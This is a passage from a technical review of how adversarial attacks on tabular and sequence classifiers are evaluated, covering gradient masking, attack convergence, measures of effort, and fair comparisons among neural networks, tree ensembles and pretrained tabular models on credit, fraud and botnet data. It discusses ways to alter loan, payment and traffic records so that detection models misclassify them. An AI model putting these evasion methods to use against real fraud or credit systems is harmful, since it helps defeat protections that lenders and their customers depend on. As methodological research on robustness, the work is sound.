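At $z = 4$ the slope is 0.018. Multiplying every score by ten leaves the predictions unchanged but shrinks the slope to about $4 \times 10^{-18}$. Software that computes the slope as one minus the predicted probability, in single precision, gets exactly zero.

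An adaptive attack accounts for the model's particular defence. If the defence uses rounding, the attacker can compute gradients as if the rounding weren't there, then check each candidate on the real model. If it inflates the scores, the attacker can attack $z$ directly. The "adaptive" in Constrained Adaptive Attack refers to its step size, and the attack does none of this automatically.

One warning sign of masking is that an attack without gradients succeeds where a gradient attack fails. MOEVA does this on botnet traffic, but the 360 constraints there are a likelier cause than useless gradients, because plain PGD fooled the 2021 botnet network every time when it ignored the constraints.

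Another warning sign is that many small steps do no better than one large step. In *Adversarial Training for Tabular Credit Scoring* (2026), a model with ordinary training predicts 16,046 defaults under FGSM and 16,047 under PGD. PGD may have got stuck, or the model may be nearly linear within the budget, in which case a single step already reaches the worst case and PGD cannot improve on it. A larger budget or a query-based attack would help distinguish these explanations.

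In the same paper, a model trained on a mixture of attacks has an AUROC of 0.904 on clean data and 0.974 under PGD, although an attack should not improve a model. The model correctly classifies 84.8% of repaid loans in both cases, but the share of defaults it classifies correctly rises from 74.8% to 93.8%. This suggests that the experiment altered only the defaulted loans, and that the model learned to treat traces of an attack as a sign of default. The attacked test records may also have been generated against an earlier model rather than the retrained one. Running a new attack on the retrained model, with loans of both classes, would test both explanations.

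### How to tell when an attack has converged

An attack has converged when more effort no longer breaks more records. Doubling the effort once isn't enough to establish this. In the botnet results, RLN's accuracy fell by only 1.8 points between 50 and 100 generations, and an experimenter might reasonably have stopped there. The next doubling, to 200, lowered it by another 70 points. Increasing the effort tenfold, at least on a sample of records, is a safer test.

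A flat curve shows only that more effort doesn't help that particular attack. CAPGD's curve on botnet traffic, for example, is flat from five steps to 100. The experimenter therefore also needs a different kind of attack and several starting points. STG is still at 95.3% on botnet traffic after 1,000 generations of MOEVA, so it may be robust, or it may be vulnerable to an attack that nobody has tried on it.

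TabTransformer's robust accuracy on Lending Club rises from 7.9% after 100 generations of MOEVA to 10.5% after 1,000, although a longer search should only lower it. Perhaps MOEVA dropped some successful records from its population in later generations. Saving each successful record as soon as it appears would prevent this.

For images, experimenters can also remove the perturbation budget and check that the attack then always succeeds. This check is less reliable for tables with immutable columns, because some records may have no valid version that fools the model at any distance. Experimenters can instead collect records that one attack has broken and count how many a second attack also breaks. Any record the second attack misses is a certain failure of that attack, because the first attack has shown that the record can be broken.

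An attack should also clearly beat random noise of the same size. In Nassiri and colleagues' experiments, the advantage over noise largely disappeared at high budgets for TabICL, a pretrained tabular model, on one dataset.

### Ways of measuring effort

How much more work MOEVA did than CAPGD depends on how work is measured. MOEVA ran ten times as many iterations, 100 compared with CAPGD's ten. It used about 250 times as many passes through the model, since 100 generations of 100 versions need 10,000 outputs, while 20 gradient steps need about 20 forward passes and 20 backward passes. Attacking TabTransformer on the phishing data took 75 seconds with MOEVA and one second with CAPGD.

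| Unit of effort | Question it suits | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Iterations | Does one attack improve if it runs longer? | an iteration can mean very different amounts of work |
| Queries | What could an outsider do before the target blocks them? | ignores work on the attacker's own computer |
| Forward and backward passes | Which gradient attack uses the model best? | ignores time spent on repairs and solvers |
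| Running time | What can a team afford to run? | depends on hardware and code |
| Tuning trials | Did the new attack get more adjustment than its rivals? | papers rarely report them |

Equal iteration counts are least useful when attacks differ in kind. BF* and MOEVA were both limited to 100 iterations, but on the TabNet model for intensive-care data, BF* took 10,472 seconds and MOEVA 77.

The number of queries is a natural measure of effort for the label-only attack that Kazoom and colleagues describe as query-efficient, because a bank can limit how many applications one person submits. But it leaves out much of the work in attacks that use a substitute model. Nassiri and colleagues train their substitute for 60 epochs (passes through the training data), but they send the target only the queries needed to train the substitute and test the final records.

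Tuning is the easiest kind of effort to overlook. *CaFA* describes tuning every attack, including its rivals, to maximise the number of valid successes. This is fairer than tuning only the new attack, though using the same number of tuning trials for each attack would be fairer still. MOEVA ran for too few generations on botnet traffic, which shows what can happen when experimenters use one setting for every dataset.

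### Ranking attacks on fixed models

To find out which attack is better, an experimenter should keep the models, records and rules the same and give each attack equal effort. *AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024) did this for image classifiers, testing 102 implementations of 20 gradient attacks on nine models. A wrapper around each model counts forward and backward passes, stops the attack after 2,000 and keeps the best altered image found. Many attack programs return only their last attempt, which isn't always the best.

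AttackBench scores an attack across all budgets instead of at one. It plots robust accuracy against ε and measures the area $A$ under the curve, where a smaller area means a stronger attack. It also builds a best-known curve from the smallest successful change that any attack found for each image, with area $A^*$. If $\rho$ is clean accuracy and $\varepsilon_0$ is the budget at which the best-known curve reaches zero, the score is

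$$\text{optimality} = \frac{\rho\,\varepsilon_0 - A}{\rho\,\varepsilon_0 - A^*}.$$

With $\rho = 0.9$, $\varepsilon_0 = 1$, $A = 0.5$ and $A^* = 0.3$, the score is 0.4/0.6, or 67%. An attack that always finds the smallest known change scores 100%, and one that never succeeds within $\varepsilon_0$ scores 0%.

Cinà and colleagues found large differences between implementations of the same attack. For APGD, the image attack whose step rule CAPGD borrows, the original code scored 90.9% on one set of tests and the ART library's version about 26%. ART defaults to five random starts instead of one, which used up the passes before the attack could try smaller budgets. On larger images, the original code scored 39.1% and the AdvLib version 97%. The original used the standard classification error, while AdvLib used a ratio of differences between the model's scores. That ratio needs at least three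 classes, so it won't work on the two-class tables in TabularBench.

Cinà and colleagues used default settings, so they ranked the programs as users download them. ART's version might do much better with a single start. Cinà and colleagues also found that none of the top attacks kept a fixed step size, and only some used momentum. This agrees with the CAPGD ablation on step sizes and makes the missing test of momentum more interesting.

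AttackBench covers only gradient attacks on images, so its method would need changes for tables. The best-known curve should count only valid records. The pool should include search attacks, because if every attack in it fails, as the three gradient attacks do on botnet traffic, the curve never falls and the score is meaningless. The limit on passes also affects the comparison, because a limit of 2,000 would stop MOEVA after 20 generations but allow CAPGD about 500 steps from each start. Plotting success against effort would show where one attack overtakes the other.

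Comparing the distances of successful attacks can also mislead. Silva and colleagues found that one black-box attack, HopSkipJump, produced about four times as many adversarial examples as another, Boundary Attack, but with a larger median distance. The medians cover different records, and HopSkipJump's probably include harder ones on which Boundary Attack failed. It would be fairer to compare distances only on records where both attacks succeeded. Adding constraints to these attacks took little extra time, so computing time is not a good reason to leave the constraints out.

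### Newer attacks and their rivals

Several tabular attacks from 2025 report improvements over earlier ones, but these three papers don't test against CAA:

| Attack | Rivals | Effort |
|---|---|---|
| CaFA | PGD, CPGD, MOEVA | up to 3,000 gradient steps, against 100 for PGD and CPGD |
| CARDIFF | PGD, CPGD, CAPGD | number of steps not stated |
| CAPX | UAP, ConAML | 30 outer and 20 inner iterations, with running time reported |

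CaFA's full version can repeat its 100-step gradient attack up to 30 times, freezing another column each time, and then call a solver. The repetitions mainly reduce the number of altered columns, so they may not explain its higher success rate. But a comparison at equal effort would give the other attacks more steps or restarts.

Dogoulis, Bernier and colleagues (2025) introduced CARDIFF in *Constraint-Guided Prediction Refinement via Deterministic Diffusion Trajectories*. It alternates PGD steps with a diffusion model, a network trained to remove noise, which pulls the record back towards valid data. CARDIFF was a weaker attack than CAPGD on Lending Club, leaving robust accuracy at 39.8% compared with 30.8%. Its average constraint violation, a sum of squared errors over six rules, was much lower, at 1.8 against 157.8. Some records still broke the rules, and Dogoulis and colleagues don't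 report how many were fully valid. CAPGD's violation was five times that of plain PGD, which is surprising for an attack that repairs its records at every step. Its configuration needs checking before anyone relies on the comparison.

CAPX, from *Constrained Adversarial Perturbation* (2025), looks for one change that works on many records at once, whereas CAA tailors the change to each record. A higher success rate for either attack therefore wouldn't make it the better method for the other's task. The paper compares CAPX with other attacks that look for a single change. It matches their iteration limits and reports a shorter running time for CAPX, so extra computing probably doesn't explain CAPX's higher success rate.

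### Ranking models under the strongest attack

Equal effort is the wrong rule for finding the most robust model, because it favours models that are merely slow to break. Here, an experimenter should run every suitable attack on each model until more effort stops helping, and count a record as robust only if it survives them all:

$$\text{robust accuracy} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}\left[F(x_i) = y_i \text{ and no attack broke } x_i\right]$$

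The effort may differ between models, such as 100 generations for one network and 1,000 for another, or an adaptive attack on only the model that needs it. Experimenters could abuse this freedom by searching harder on rival models than on their own. They should therefore set a minimum effort for every model and decide the stopping rule before they see any results.

It is still worth testing models against a limited attacker. A bank, for example, may want to know which model holds up against an attacker who can make only 1,000 queries. The benchmark should then apply the same limit to every model and include it in the result's name, because the ranking holds only for attackers with that limit.

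Publishing the altered records would make either kind of ranking easier to check. Anyone could then confirm a successful attack by running the model once on the altered record and making sure the record follows the rules. Testing a record that survived means trying stronger attacks on it, so other researchers need the surviving records too.

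## Comparing neural networks, tree ensembles and pretrained tabular models

The gradient attacks that work well on neural networks can't run on tree ensembles, so an experimenter who changes the model family often has to change the attack too, which confounds the effects of the two.

### Why gradients find nothing in a tree

A decision tree asks threshold questions until it reaches a leaf, which holds a fixed value. An ensemble adds up the leaf values of many trees. Take an invented lender's model with two trees of one question each:

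| Question | Value if yes | Value if no |
|---|---|---|
| Is income below $50,000? | −1 | +2 |
| Is the loan below $9,000? | +0.5 | −1 |

The lender approves applicants whose total score is above zero. An applicant with an income of $48,000 requesting a $10,000 loan scores −2. Claiming $1,000 more income leaves the score at −2, but claiming $2,000 more raises it to +1. The slope is zero between thresholds, so PGD never changes the application.

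Estimating the slope from small test steps rarely helps. If a larger ensemble has 100 income thresholds spread evenly across the column's range, a step of 0.0001 of that range in either direction crosses a threshold for only about 2% of applicants. *Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks* (2026) reports that XGBoost had a robustness score of 0.977 on phishing data under ZOO, which estimates slopes from small differences, but only 0.372 under Square Attack, which tries larger random changes. After retraining on records altered by Square Attack, the Square Attack score rose to 0.755 and the ZOO score fell to 0.928. An experimenter who ran only ZOO would have concluded that retraining made the model slightly less robust.

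### Substitutes for gradients

Kantchelian, Tygar and Joseph (2015), in *Evasion and Hardening of Tree Ensemble Classifiers*, turned the attack into a mixed-integer linear program, an optimisation problem in which some variables can only be 0 or 1. Each threshold question gets one such variable. Each leaf $i$ gets a variable $l_i$, which is 1 if the record reaches that leaf. The constraints keep the answers consistent (an income below $50,000 is also below $60,000) and allow exactly one leaf per tree. If $v_i$ is the value of leaf $i$, the program for a rejected applicant is

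$$\text{minimise } d(x,x') \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_i v_i\, l_i \ge 0 .$$

The two-tree model has four combinations of answers. Only the two with an income of at least $50,000 give a positive total, and one of them requires no change to the loan. The smallest successful change is therefore to raise income by $2,000, or 0.067 standard deviations if incomes have a standard deviation of $30,000. Real ensembles have far too many combinations to list. Kantchelian and colleagues proved that the problem is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case, but they report acceptable running times on common models.

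*Cost-Aware Robust Tree Ensembles for Security Applications* (2019) calls this attack the strongest white-box attack on trees, because the solver either finds the smallest successful change or proves that none exists. The solver can also minimise any linear cost, so it would suit a case where each forged document has a fixed price.

The smallest input change that alters a model's prediction is an attractive common measure because, with an exact search, it depends on the model and not the attack. Kantchelian and colleagues used it on handwritten digits to compare boosted trees and random forests (which average many trees grown on random samples) with logistic regression, support vector machines and neural networks. Tree ensembles were the most brittle despite competitive accuracy. But the integer program used to search for these changes is exact only for trees. An approximate search on another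 model can overestimate the change needed, which makes trees look worse by comparison. The results also depend on how the size of a change is measured. *Cost-Aware Robust Tree Ensembles* reports that hardening trees against changes to a few columns made them weaker against $\ell_1$ and $\ell_2$ attacks.

| Substitute | Models it can attack | Problem for comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Integer programming | tree ensembles | rivals usually get an approximate search |
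| Queries or genetic search | all | a limit that suits one family may be too low for another |
| Transfer from a surrogate | all | favours models that differ from the surrogate |

A query-based attack can also succeed too often for its success rate to rank model families. Kazoom and colleagues report success rates often above 95% on classical models, ensembles and transformers. A benchmark would then have to compare the families by the number of queries the attack needs or the size of the changes it makes.

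### Square Attack in FraudBench

Zeng and colleagues used Square Attack to compare a neural network, XGBoost and an ensemble that averages the fraud probabilities from logistic regression, XGBoost and the network. Square Attack makes random changes and keeps those that help the attack. It was built for images, where it alters square blocks of neighbouring pixels. Neighbouring columns in a table may be unrelated, so the column order could affect the attack's strength.

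These are the PR-AUC scores at ε = 0.1, averaged over three seeds:

| Dataset | Model | Before attack | Unconstrained | Filtered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IEEE-CIS | neural network | 0.433 | 0.109 | 0.432 |
| IEEE-CIS | mixed ensemble | not published | 0.063 | 0.516 |
| IEEE-CIS | XGBoost | not published | 0.037 | 0.548 |
| Lending Club | neural network | 0.308 | 0.121 | 0.305 |
| Lending Club | mixed ensemble | not published | 0.139 | 0.367 |
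| Lending Club | XGBoost | not published | 0.179 | 0.360 |
| Sparkov | neural network | 0.626 | 0.003 | 0.625 |
| Sparkov | mixed ensemble | not published | 0.074 | 0.507 |
| Sparkov | XGBoost | not published | 0.109 | 0.678 |

On IEEE-CIS, filtering out invalid records completely reverses the ranking of the models. Zeng and colleagues take this as evidence that the evaluation protocol can change which model looks best.

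A simpler explanation is that filtering mostly restores the clean scores, as it did under CAPGD. The network's filtered scores are within 0.003 of its clean ones on all three datasets. If the same is true of the other two models, 0.548 and 0.516 are roughly their clean scores, and XGBoost comes first because it detects fraud better without an attack. Only 3.2% of the records altered to fool XGBoost on IEEE-CIS were valid, so the filter left little of the attack to measure. Clean scores for the other two models would show whether this explanation is right.

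The unconstrained ranking is not much more reliable. XGBoost's PR-AUC of 0.037 is close to the 0.035 expected from random ordering, yet the attack flipped fewer of its predictions (109) than of the network's (192). PR-AUC depends on how the model orders records, so it can fall sharply even if few records cross the cut-off.

When the attack repairs records and freezes immutable columns, the mixed ensemble scores 0.030 on IEEE-CIS and the network scores 0.412. Zeng and colleagues list only CAPGD for that treatment, but CAPGD needs gradients and the ensemble contains XGBoost, which is not differentiable. They don't explain how they attacked the ensemble, so this gap is weak evidence about ensembles.

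### The same trees at 0.774 and 0.002

On the anonymised card data, XGBoost has a PR-AUC of 0.774 under Square Attack, which flipped an average of 0.7 records per run. Under HopSkipJump, its PR-AUC is 0.002, about what random ordering would give with so few frauds.

The two attacks probably didn't have the same budget. Zeng and colleagues give ε = 0.1 for Square Attack but state no budget for HopSkipJump, which is normally unbounded. HopSkipJump starts from a record that already has the wrong label and moves it towards the original while keeping that label, so it can succeed on almost any record.

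The other datasets don't show the same gap. On Lending Club, XGBoost scores 0.179 under Square Attack and 0.185 under HopSkipJump. On IEEE-CIS, it scores 0.037 and 0.060. However, HopSkipJump ran with only one seed on Lending Club and two on IEEE-CIS. It also stops just past the decision boundary, so the records it changes may not fall far in the ranking. To compare the attacks fairly, Zeng and colleagues could restore every record that HopSkipJump moved by more than 0.1 to its original and recalculate the score.

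### Pretrained models under attack

Pretrained tabular models such as TabPFNv2 and TabICL learn from large numbers of synthetic tables before they see the user's data. The user then supplies a set of labelled rows, called the context, along with the rows to classify. The model's weights don't change, so the context serves as the training set.

*On the Robustness of Tabular Foundation Models* tested both on three TabularBench datasets. Their limit of 500 columns ruled out the botnet and malware data. The study used CAA with an $\ell_2$ budget of 0.5, but tree ensembles faced only its genetic search. The scores are the percentage of positive cases, such as defaulted loans, that each model catches before and after the attack:

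| Model | Lending Club | Phishing | Intensive care |
|---|---|---|---|
| STG | 66.0 → 52.6 | 93.3 → 56.9 | 77.6 → 63.6 |
| VIME | 67.1 → 2.8 | 92.5 → 47.1 | 72.3 → 50.3 |
| RLN | 68.1 → 0.0 | 94.4 → 10.6 | 77.5 → 60.9 |
| Random forest | 64.6 → 27.5 | 95.9 → 48.3 | 49.3 → 11.0 |
| XGBoost | 67.9 → 10.3 | 97.4 → 16.3 | 80.4 → 35.7 |
| TabPFNv2 | 59.7 → 9.0 | 97.1 → 25.2 | 70.7 → 30.8 |
| TabICL | 59.6 → 10.2 | 96.7 → 20.2 | 75.5 → 30.5 |

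The study's introduction compares scores on Lending Club of 8.5% for TabPFNv2 and 10.2% for TabICL with 52.6% for STG, and concludes that pretrained models are generally more vulnerable than the best specialised ones. (Other parts of the paper give TabPFNv2's score as 9.0% or 9.2%.) The conclusion is accurate, but it compares two pretrained models with the best of seven rivals. Both pretrained models did better on Lending Club than the other four specialised networks, which scored between 0% and 5.6%, so the gap reflects STG's robustness more than the effect of pretraining.

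The search may also have stopped too early. The main results use 100 generations, and increasing the number from 50 to 200 more than halved both pretrained models' robust accuracy on phishing data.

### Choosing the context

The study limited the context to 10,000 rows, although Lending Club has about 915,000 training rows. To avoid an unlucky sample, it drew contexts with ten seeds, with and without rebalancing the classes, and kept the context that gave TabPFNv2 its best validation score. If the validation scores are roughly normal, the best of ten is on average about 1.5 standard deviations above the mean. The study used the same context for TabICL, although it was selected using only TabPFNv2's scores. The published error margins cover only the randomness in the attack, so they don't show how much robust accuracy would vary with another context.

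The study also attacked copies of each pretrained model, varying the copy's context, and then tried the altered records on the original. On Lending Club, TabPFNv2 detected 9.2% of defaults when the copy had the same context as the original. It detected 32.6% when the copy's context was a fresh sample of 10,000 rows, with a standard deviation of 10.1 points, and 46.0% when the copy had only a tenth of the original context. An attacker who can read the context therefore has a large advantage over one who only has similar data.

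The study tested contexts of 1,000, 5,000 and 10,000 rows, and size made little difference in most cases. The exception was TabPFNv2 on Lending Club. Its robust accuracy fell sharply as the context grew, and the headline figure comes from the size at which it did worst. The study suggests that the model overfitted to the sample. A larger context might also have led the model to flag fewer loans as likely defaults, which would lower robust accuracy even if the model were no easier to fool.

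### Replaying the same altered records

Transfer offers a test that every family can take. The experimenter creates altered records against one model and submits the same records to all the others. The study did this for all nine of its models. For each target, the table compares the direct attack with the most damaging set of records made for a different model. Lower figures mean a stronger attack:

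| Target | Lending Club, direct | Lending Club, best transfer | Phishing, direct | Phishing, best transfer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| STG | 52.6 | 59.8 (TabTransformer) | 56.9 | 81.3 (VIME) |
| Random forest | 27.5 | 6.5 (VIME) | 48.3 | 76.3 (RLN) |
| XGBoost | 10.3 | 10.2 (VIME) | 16.3 | 46.6 (TabTransformer) |
| TabPFNv2 | 9.2 | 9.9 (VIME) | 25.4 | 62.5 (XGBoost) |
| TabICL | 10.1 | 8.8 (VIME) | 20.3 | 17.5 (RLN) |

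Under the genetic search, the random forest scored 27.5% on Lending Club, the second-best result in the study. Records made to fool VIME, a neural network, cut that score to 6.5%, below both pretrained models, so the genetic search had evidently missed many records that could be altered to fool the forest. However, TabularBench's scalers can depend on the model, so a change within VIME's perturbation budget might exceed the forest's.

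CAPGD, the gradient half of CAA, was also a weak attack against TabICL on the phishing dataset. It left TabICL at 82.9% accuracy, while adversarial records made for RLN lowered it to 17.5%. Most of RLN's own drop in accuracy came from gradients, since CAPGD alone brought it down to 11.5%. RLN's gradients therefore fool TabICL far better than TabICL's own do, which is a strong sign of gradient masking.

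Replaying one set of altered records doesn't guarantee a fair ranking, though. On phishing data, the records made for RLN leave TabPFNv2 at 63.0% and TabICL at 17.5%, while those made for the random forest leave the two models at 72.3% and 72.6%. A model can do well just because it differs from the one the attacker used to make the records. Pooling altered records from several source models in different families is safer.

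Nassiri and colleagues instead train a separate surrogate for each target, using the same procedure for TabPFN-2.5, TabICL and XGBoost. Each surrogate is a network with two hidden layers of 128 units, trained to reproduce the target's probabilities, and each gets the same 50-step gradient attack. The researchers also measure how often surrogate and target agree on unaltered records, but high agreement there doesn't guarantee agreement on altered ones. A smooth network may copy another smooth model more faithfully than it copies the stepwise predictions of a tree ensemble, which would make XGBoost look more robust than it is.

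### Kernel machines and a shrinking test set

Kernel machines have gradients, so Yadav and colleagues could run CaFA on them and on neural networks. They tested kernel ridge regression and a recursive feature machine, a kernel machine that also learns which features matter for similarity. These are the accuracies in percent, where the attacked figures cover only records that satisfy the mined rules after repair:

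| Dataset | Model | Clean | ε = 0.01 | ε = 0.03 | ε = 0.075 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing | neural network | 94.8 | 42.0 | 38.1 | 31.5 |
| Phishing | kernel ridge | 92.6 | 31.1 | 36.8 | 32.2 |
| Phishing | feature machine | 95.2 | 63.5 | 56.4 | 41.8 |
| Bank marketing | neural network | 87.8 | 84.3 | 80.8 | 64.6 |
| Bank marketing | kernel ridge | 89.7 | 85.7 | 85.6 | 85.9 |
| Bank marketing | feature machine | 89.7 | 75.0 | 66.2 | 70.8 |
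| Adult | neural network | 84.3 | 64.2 | 61.3 | 60.0 |
| Adult | kernel ridge | 72.4 | 51.2 | 45.4 | 40.0 |
| Adult | feature machine | 80.8 | 38.0 | 33.7 | 30.4 |

Yadav and colleagues conclude that kernel machines are more robust than the neural network on the phishing and bank data, and less robust on Adult. But neither kernel machine beats the network consistently on both the phishing and bank data. The feature machine beats it at every budget on the phishing data but loses at two of three on the bank data, and kernel ridge regression does the reverse.

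Scoring only valid records makes even these differences uncertain, because each model and budget leaves a different set of records. Yadav and colleagues don't report how many remain. The change in records probably explains why kernel ridge regression's accuracy on phishing data rises from 31.1% to 36.8% when the attacker gets three times the budget. On the bank data, its accuracy before the repair step was 91.9% at the largest budget, higher than its clean accuracy. Replacing invalid records with their originals, as TabularBench does, would keep the test set the same for every model.

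### Matching clean performance

On Adult, kernel ridge regression has a clean accuracy of 72.4%, 11.9 points below the network's, so comparing their final accuracies is unfair. Comparing how much accuracy each model loses is fairer, and the network still does better, losing 24.3 points at the largest budget while kernel ridge regression loses 32.4. The low clean accuracy is also a warning, because about 76% of the people in Adult belong to one class, so a model that always predicted that class would score higher.

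Subtracting clean performance can also change a conclusion. *A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) compared TabPFN with XGBoost on 49 datasets, with ten seeds each, and reports that TabPFN leads by 0.014 to 0.046 under all eight kinds of corruption tested. But TabPFN already led by 0.026 on clean data, and its lead shrank under five of the eight corruptions, so most of its advantage under corruption reflects its better clean performance.

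When the score counts only positive cases, the cut-off matters as much as the model. On Lending Club, STG and TabPFNv2 rank loans about equally well, with AUROCs of 0.707 and 0.712. Their published precision and recall imply that STG flags about 42% of all loans as likely defaults and TabPFNv2 about 35%. STG therefore catches more defaults before any attack, and an attacker may have to change each one more to get it past the cut-off. This probably explains part, but not all, of the gap between their scores of 52.6% and 9.0%.

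The extreme case is in the same study's extra results on HELOC, a set of home-equity credit records. After adversarial training, TabNet labelled every applicant as positive and scored 100% both before and after the attack. The study describes this result as unrepresentative. Experimenters can avoid the problem by setting each model's cut-off before the attack so that all models flag the same share of clean records.

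Yadav and colleagues used another form of matching in their image experiments. They took 388 pictures of clothing that every model classified correctly and, for each model, estimated the smallest change to each picture that would cause a misclassification. The same method would work for tables. It makes clean accuracy equal on the selected records and lets each record serve as its own control, but it excludes records that only some of the models classify correctly.

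### Matching tuning and training data

In the study of pretrained models, TabPFNv2 and TabICL ran with nearly default settings, whereas every other model was tuned for 100 rounds. Yadav and colleagues tried 40 combinations of settings for kernel ridge regression, up to 200 for the feature machine and 108 for the neural network. Equal numbers of trials would be fairer, but the rule for choosing settings also matters. Yadav and colleagues kept the settings with the best clean accuracy, which their image experiments suggest can favour less robust versions. With one common kernel, settings that made similarity fall off faster with distance often lowered clean accuracy but raised robust accuracy under stronger attacks. Plotting clean against robust accuracy for every setting would show whether one model family is better throughout or only at the chosen settings.

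Comparisons also need to control for defences. The study of pretrained models found that replacing context rows with attacked versions raised TabPFNv2 from 9.0% to 41.2% on Lending Club. The fair comparison is with adversarially trained networks, such as RLN at 63.0%, not with undefended RLN at 0%.

Training data is the hardest thing to match between model families. Nassiri and colleagues gave TabPFN-2.5, TabICL and XGBoost the same 2,000 rows, which removes one difference but may favour the pretrained models, since they have already learned from synthetic tables and XGBoost has not. On Lending Club, XGBoost had about 90 times as many rows as TabPFNv2. This is closer to how a lender would use each model, but any difference in robustness could come from either the model family or the amount of data. Training a second XGBoost model on TabPFNv2's 10,000 context rows would separate the two effects.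 If its robust accuracy stayed near 10%, the amount of data would matter little, but if it changed a lot, the amount of data could explain much of any difference between the families.

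## What changes when the data are sequences

A row in a table has a fixed set of columns, but a sequence can grow, and the order and timing of its entries can matter as much as their values. Attackers can therefore make changes that a perturbation budget defined over columns doesn't measure, such as adding or delaying a payment.

### What an attacker can edit

An event sequence lists separate events at irregular times, such as card payments, clicks or medical visits. A numerical time series records measurements at regular intervals, such as hourly electricity demand. Network traffic is a stream of packets, each with a size and a time.

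| Data | Typical edits | Usual limit on the attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Event sequence | replace, insert, delete or append an event, or shift its time | someone else keeps the record of past events |
| Numerical time series | add noise to some or all measurements | the noise must pass for ordinary variation |
| Network traffic | send extra packets, or pad or delay existing ones | the connection must still work |

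The survey *When AI Meets Wall Street* (2026) notes that time-series attacks spread small changes over many time steps, while transaction attacks can succeed by altering a few records. Changes to malware are limited in much the same way as changes to network traffic. According to *An Adversarial Robust Behavior Sequence Anomaly Detection Approach* (2025), attackers insert harmless actions into a program's behaviour because deleting or changing its real actions might break the program.

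Bank customers face a stricter limit, since they can add payments but can't change past ones. Replacing past events therefore makes sense only for an attacker who can tamper with the bank's records. But if a model takes only the latest 300 payments as input, a customer can indirectly remove the ten oldest by making ten new ones.

### Counting edits

Edit distance is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and replacements that turns one sequence into another. If $d(i,j)$ is the distance between the first $i$ events of sequence $a$ and the first $j$ events of sequence $b$, then $d(i,0)=i$, $d(0,j)=j$ and

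$$d(i,j)=\min\begin{cases} d(i-1,j)+1\\ d(i,j-1)+1\\ d(i-1,j-1)+\mathbf{1}[a_i\neq b_j]\end{cases}$$

The example card history is grocery store, pharmacy, cash machine, bookstore. Appending a cinema ticket is one edit. Appending the ticket and deleting the grocery payment takes two, although all four positions then differ from the original.

The count takes no account of time. Chakraborty, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Differentiable Adversarial Attacks for Marked Temporal Point Processes*, add it with the distance

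$$\sum_i \Big(\big|(t'_i-t'_1)-(t_i-t_1)\big| + \rho\,\mathbf{1}[c'_i\neq c_i]\Big),$$

where $t_i$ is the time of event $i$, $c_i$ is its type and $\rho$ sets the price of a changed type. Delaying every payment by a week gives a distance of zero, because the gaps stay the same. Now suppose two payments of different types in the middle of a history are ten seconds apart, and the attacker delays the earlier one by 11 seconds. The payments swap places, and the distance is $11+2\rho$. A small delay can therefore be a larger edit than a long one.

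### From a payment to a token

Many sequence models need a finite vocabulary, so experimenters turn each event into a token. In *Gradient-based adversarial attacks on categorical sequence models via traversing an embedded world*, Fursov, Zaytsev and colleagues (2020) use the token 4814_1030_3 for merchant code 4814, transaction type 1030 and amount bin 3. The bins are numbered from 0 for the smallest payments to 9 for the largest, and each holds a tenth of all payments.

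The number of bins determines how much money one edit can represent. Suppose that payments at the example bank have a median of $25 and that their logarithms follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1.2:

| Payment | Its bin, with 10 bins | Its bin, with 100 bins |
|---|---|---|
| Pharmacy, $13.50 | $13.32 to $18.45 | $13.32 to $13.79 |
| Bookstore, $18.99 | $18.45 to $25.00 | $18.45 to $19.03 |
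| Grocery store, $42.10 | $33.88 to $46.91 | $41.01 to $42.38 |
| Cash machine, $200.00 | $116 and above | $180 to $204 |

When amounts are grouped into ten bins, a $5,000 withdrawal has the same token as a $200 one, so changing one to the other counts as zero edits and can't affect the model's output. With 100 bins, the change counts as one edit, but so does changing a pharmacy payment from $13.50 to $14.00. A benchmark should therefore report the amount of money an attack adds or moves as well as the number of edits.

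### The first experiments on bank transactions

Fursov and colleagues (2020) tested four attacks on a dataset for predicting customers' gender from three days of transactions, about ten events on average. HotFlip uses gradients to choose which token to replace. The other three encode the whole sequence as a vector, move the vector and decode it back. The random walk moves the vector at random, MCMC favours moves that fool the model or keep the edit distance small, and CASCADA follows gradients.

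The target was a logistic regression on TF-IDF features, which count each token and give more weight to rare ones. The surrogate was an LSTM, a network that reads events in order. Standard TF-IDF features ignore order, so the position of an edit in the history doesn't affect a target that uses them.

| Attack | Bank data: share of events edited | Bank data: accuracy lost (points) | Health insurance: share edited | Health insurance: accuracy lost (points) |
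|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotFlip | 10% | 26 | 46% | 92 |
| CASCADA | 20% | 32 | 49% | 26 |
| Random walk | 56% | 40 | 73% | 47 |
| MCMC | 72% | 55 | 70% | 29 |

The study was designed to keep the amount of editing similar across attacks, but on the bank data the attacks changed anywhere from about one event in ten to seven in ten. Attacks that edited more also ranked higher, without exception, so the bank results don't show which attack is best. The health-insurance results are clearer, because HotFlip did the most damage with the fewest edits.

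These attacks could change any event. The study also tested an attack limited to adding tokens, but only on news headlines. It lowered the model's accuracy by 62 points, as much as the unrestricted attack did, but edited 51% of the text, compared with 39% for the unrestricted attack.

### Replacing events or appending them

Fursov and colleagues' 2021 study made this comparison on four bank datasets. The task in two of them is to predict a customer's age group, in the third whether a customer will leave the bank, and in the fourth whether a borrower will default. The main target was a GRU, another network that reads events in order. The researchers trained it on 65% of the data and the attacker's substitute model on the other 35%.

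To replace an event, their FGSM attack moves the event's embedding along the gradient and picks the nearest real token. Concat FGSM does the same with newly appended events. The table gives the share of predictions that changed, with the average number of edits in brackets:

| Dataset | Replace, GRU substitute | Append, GRU substitute | Append, white-box | Append, CNN substitute, LSTM target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
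| Age 1 | 51% (1.8) | 53% (4) | 100% (4) | 70% (4) |
| Age 2 | 79% (3.5) | 81% (4) | 95% (4) | 20% (4) |
| Client leaving | 53% (8.7) | 54% (4) | 65% (4) | 57% (4) |
| Default | 33% (8.4) | 56% (6) | 86% (6) | 36% (6) |

Appending events is the more realistic attack, and it changed at least as many predictions as replacing them on every dataset. On the last two datasets it also needed fewer edits. The paper nevertheless concludes that appending performs worse, probably because its "normalised accuracy drop" divides each success by the number of edits. Concat FGSM always appends four events on the first three datasets, even when one would be enough, so it can't score above 0.25 there.

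The 2020 study uses the same name for a different formula. If four appended events bring a history to 100 events and change the prediction, the 2020 formula gives 96/99, or 0.97, and the 2021 formula gives 0.25.

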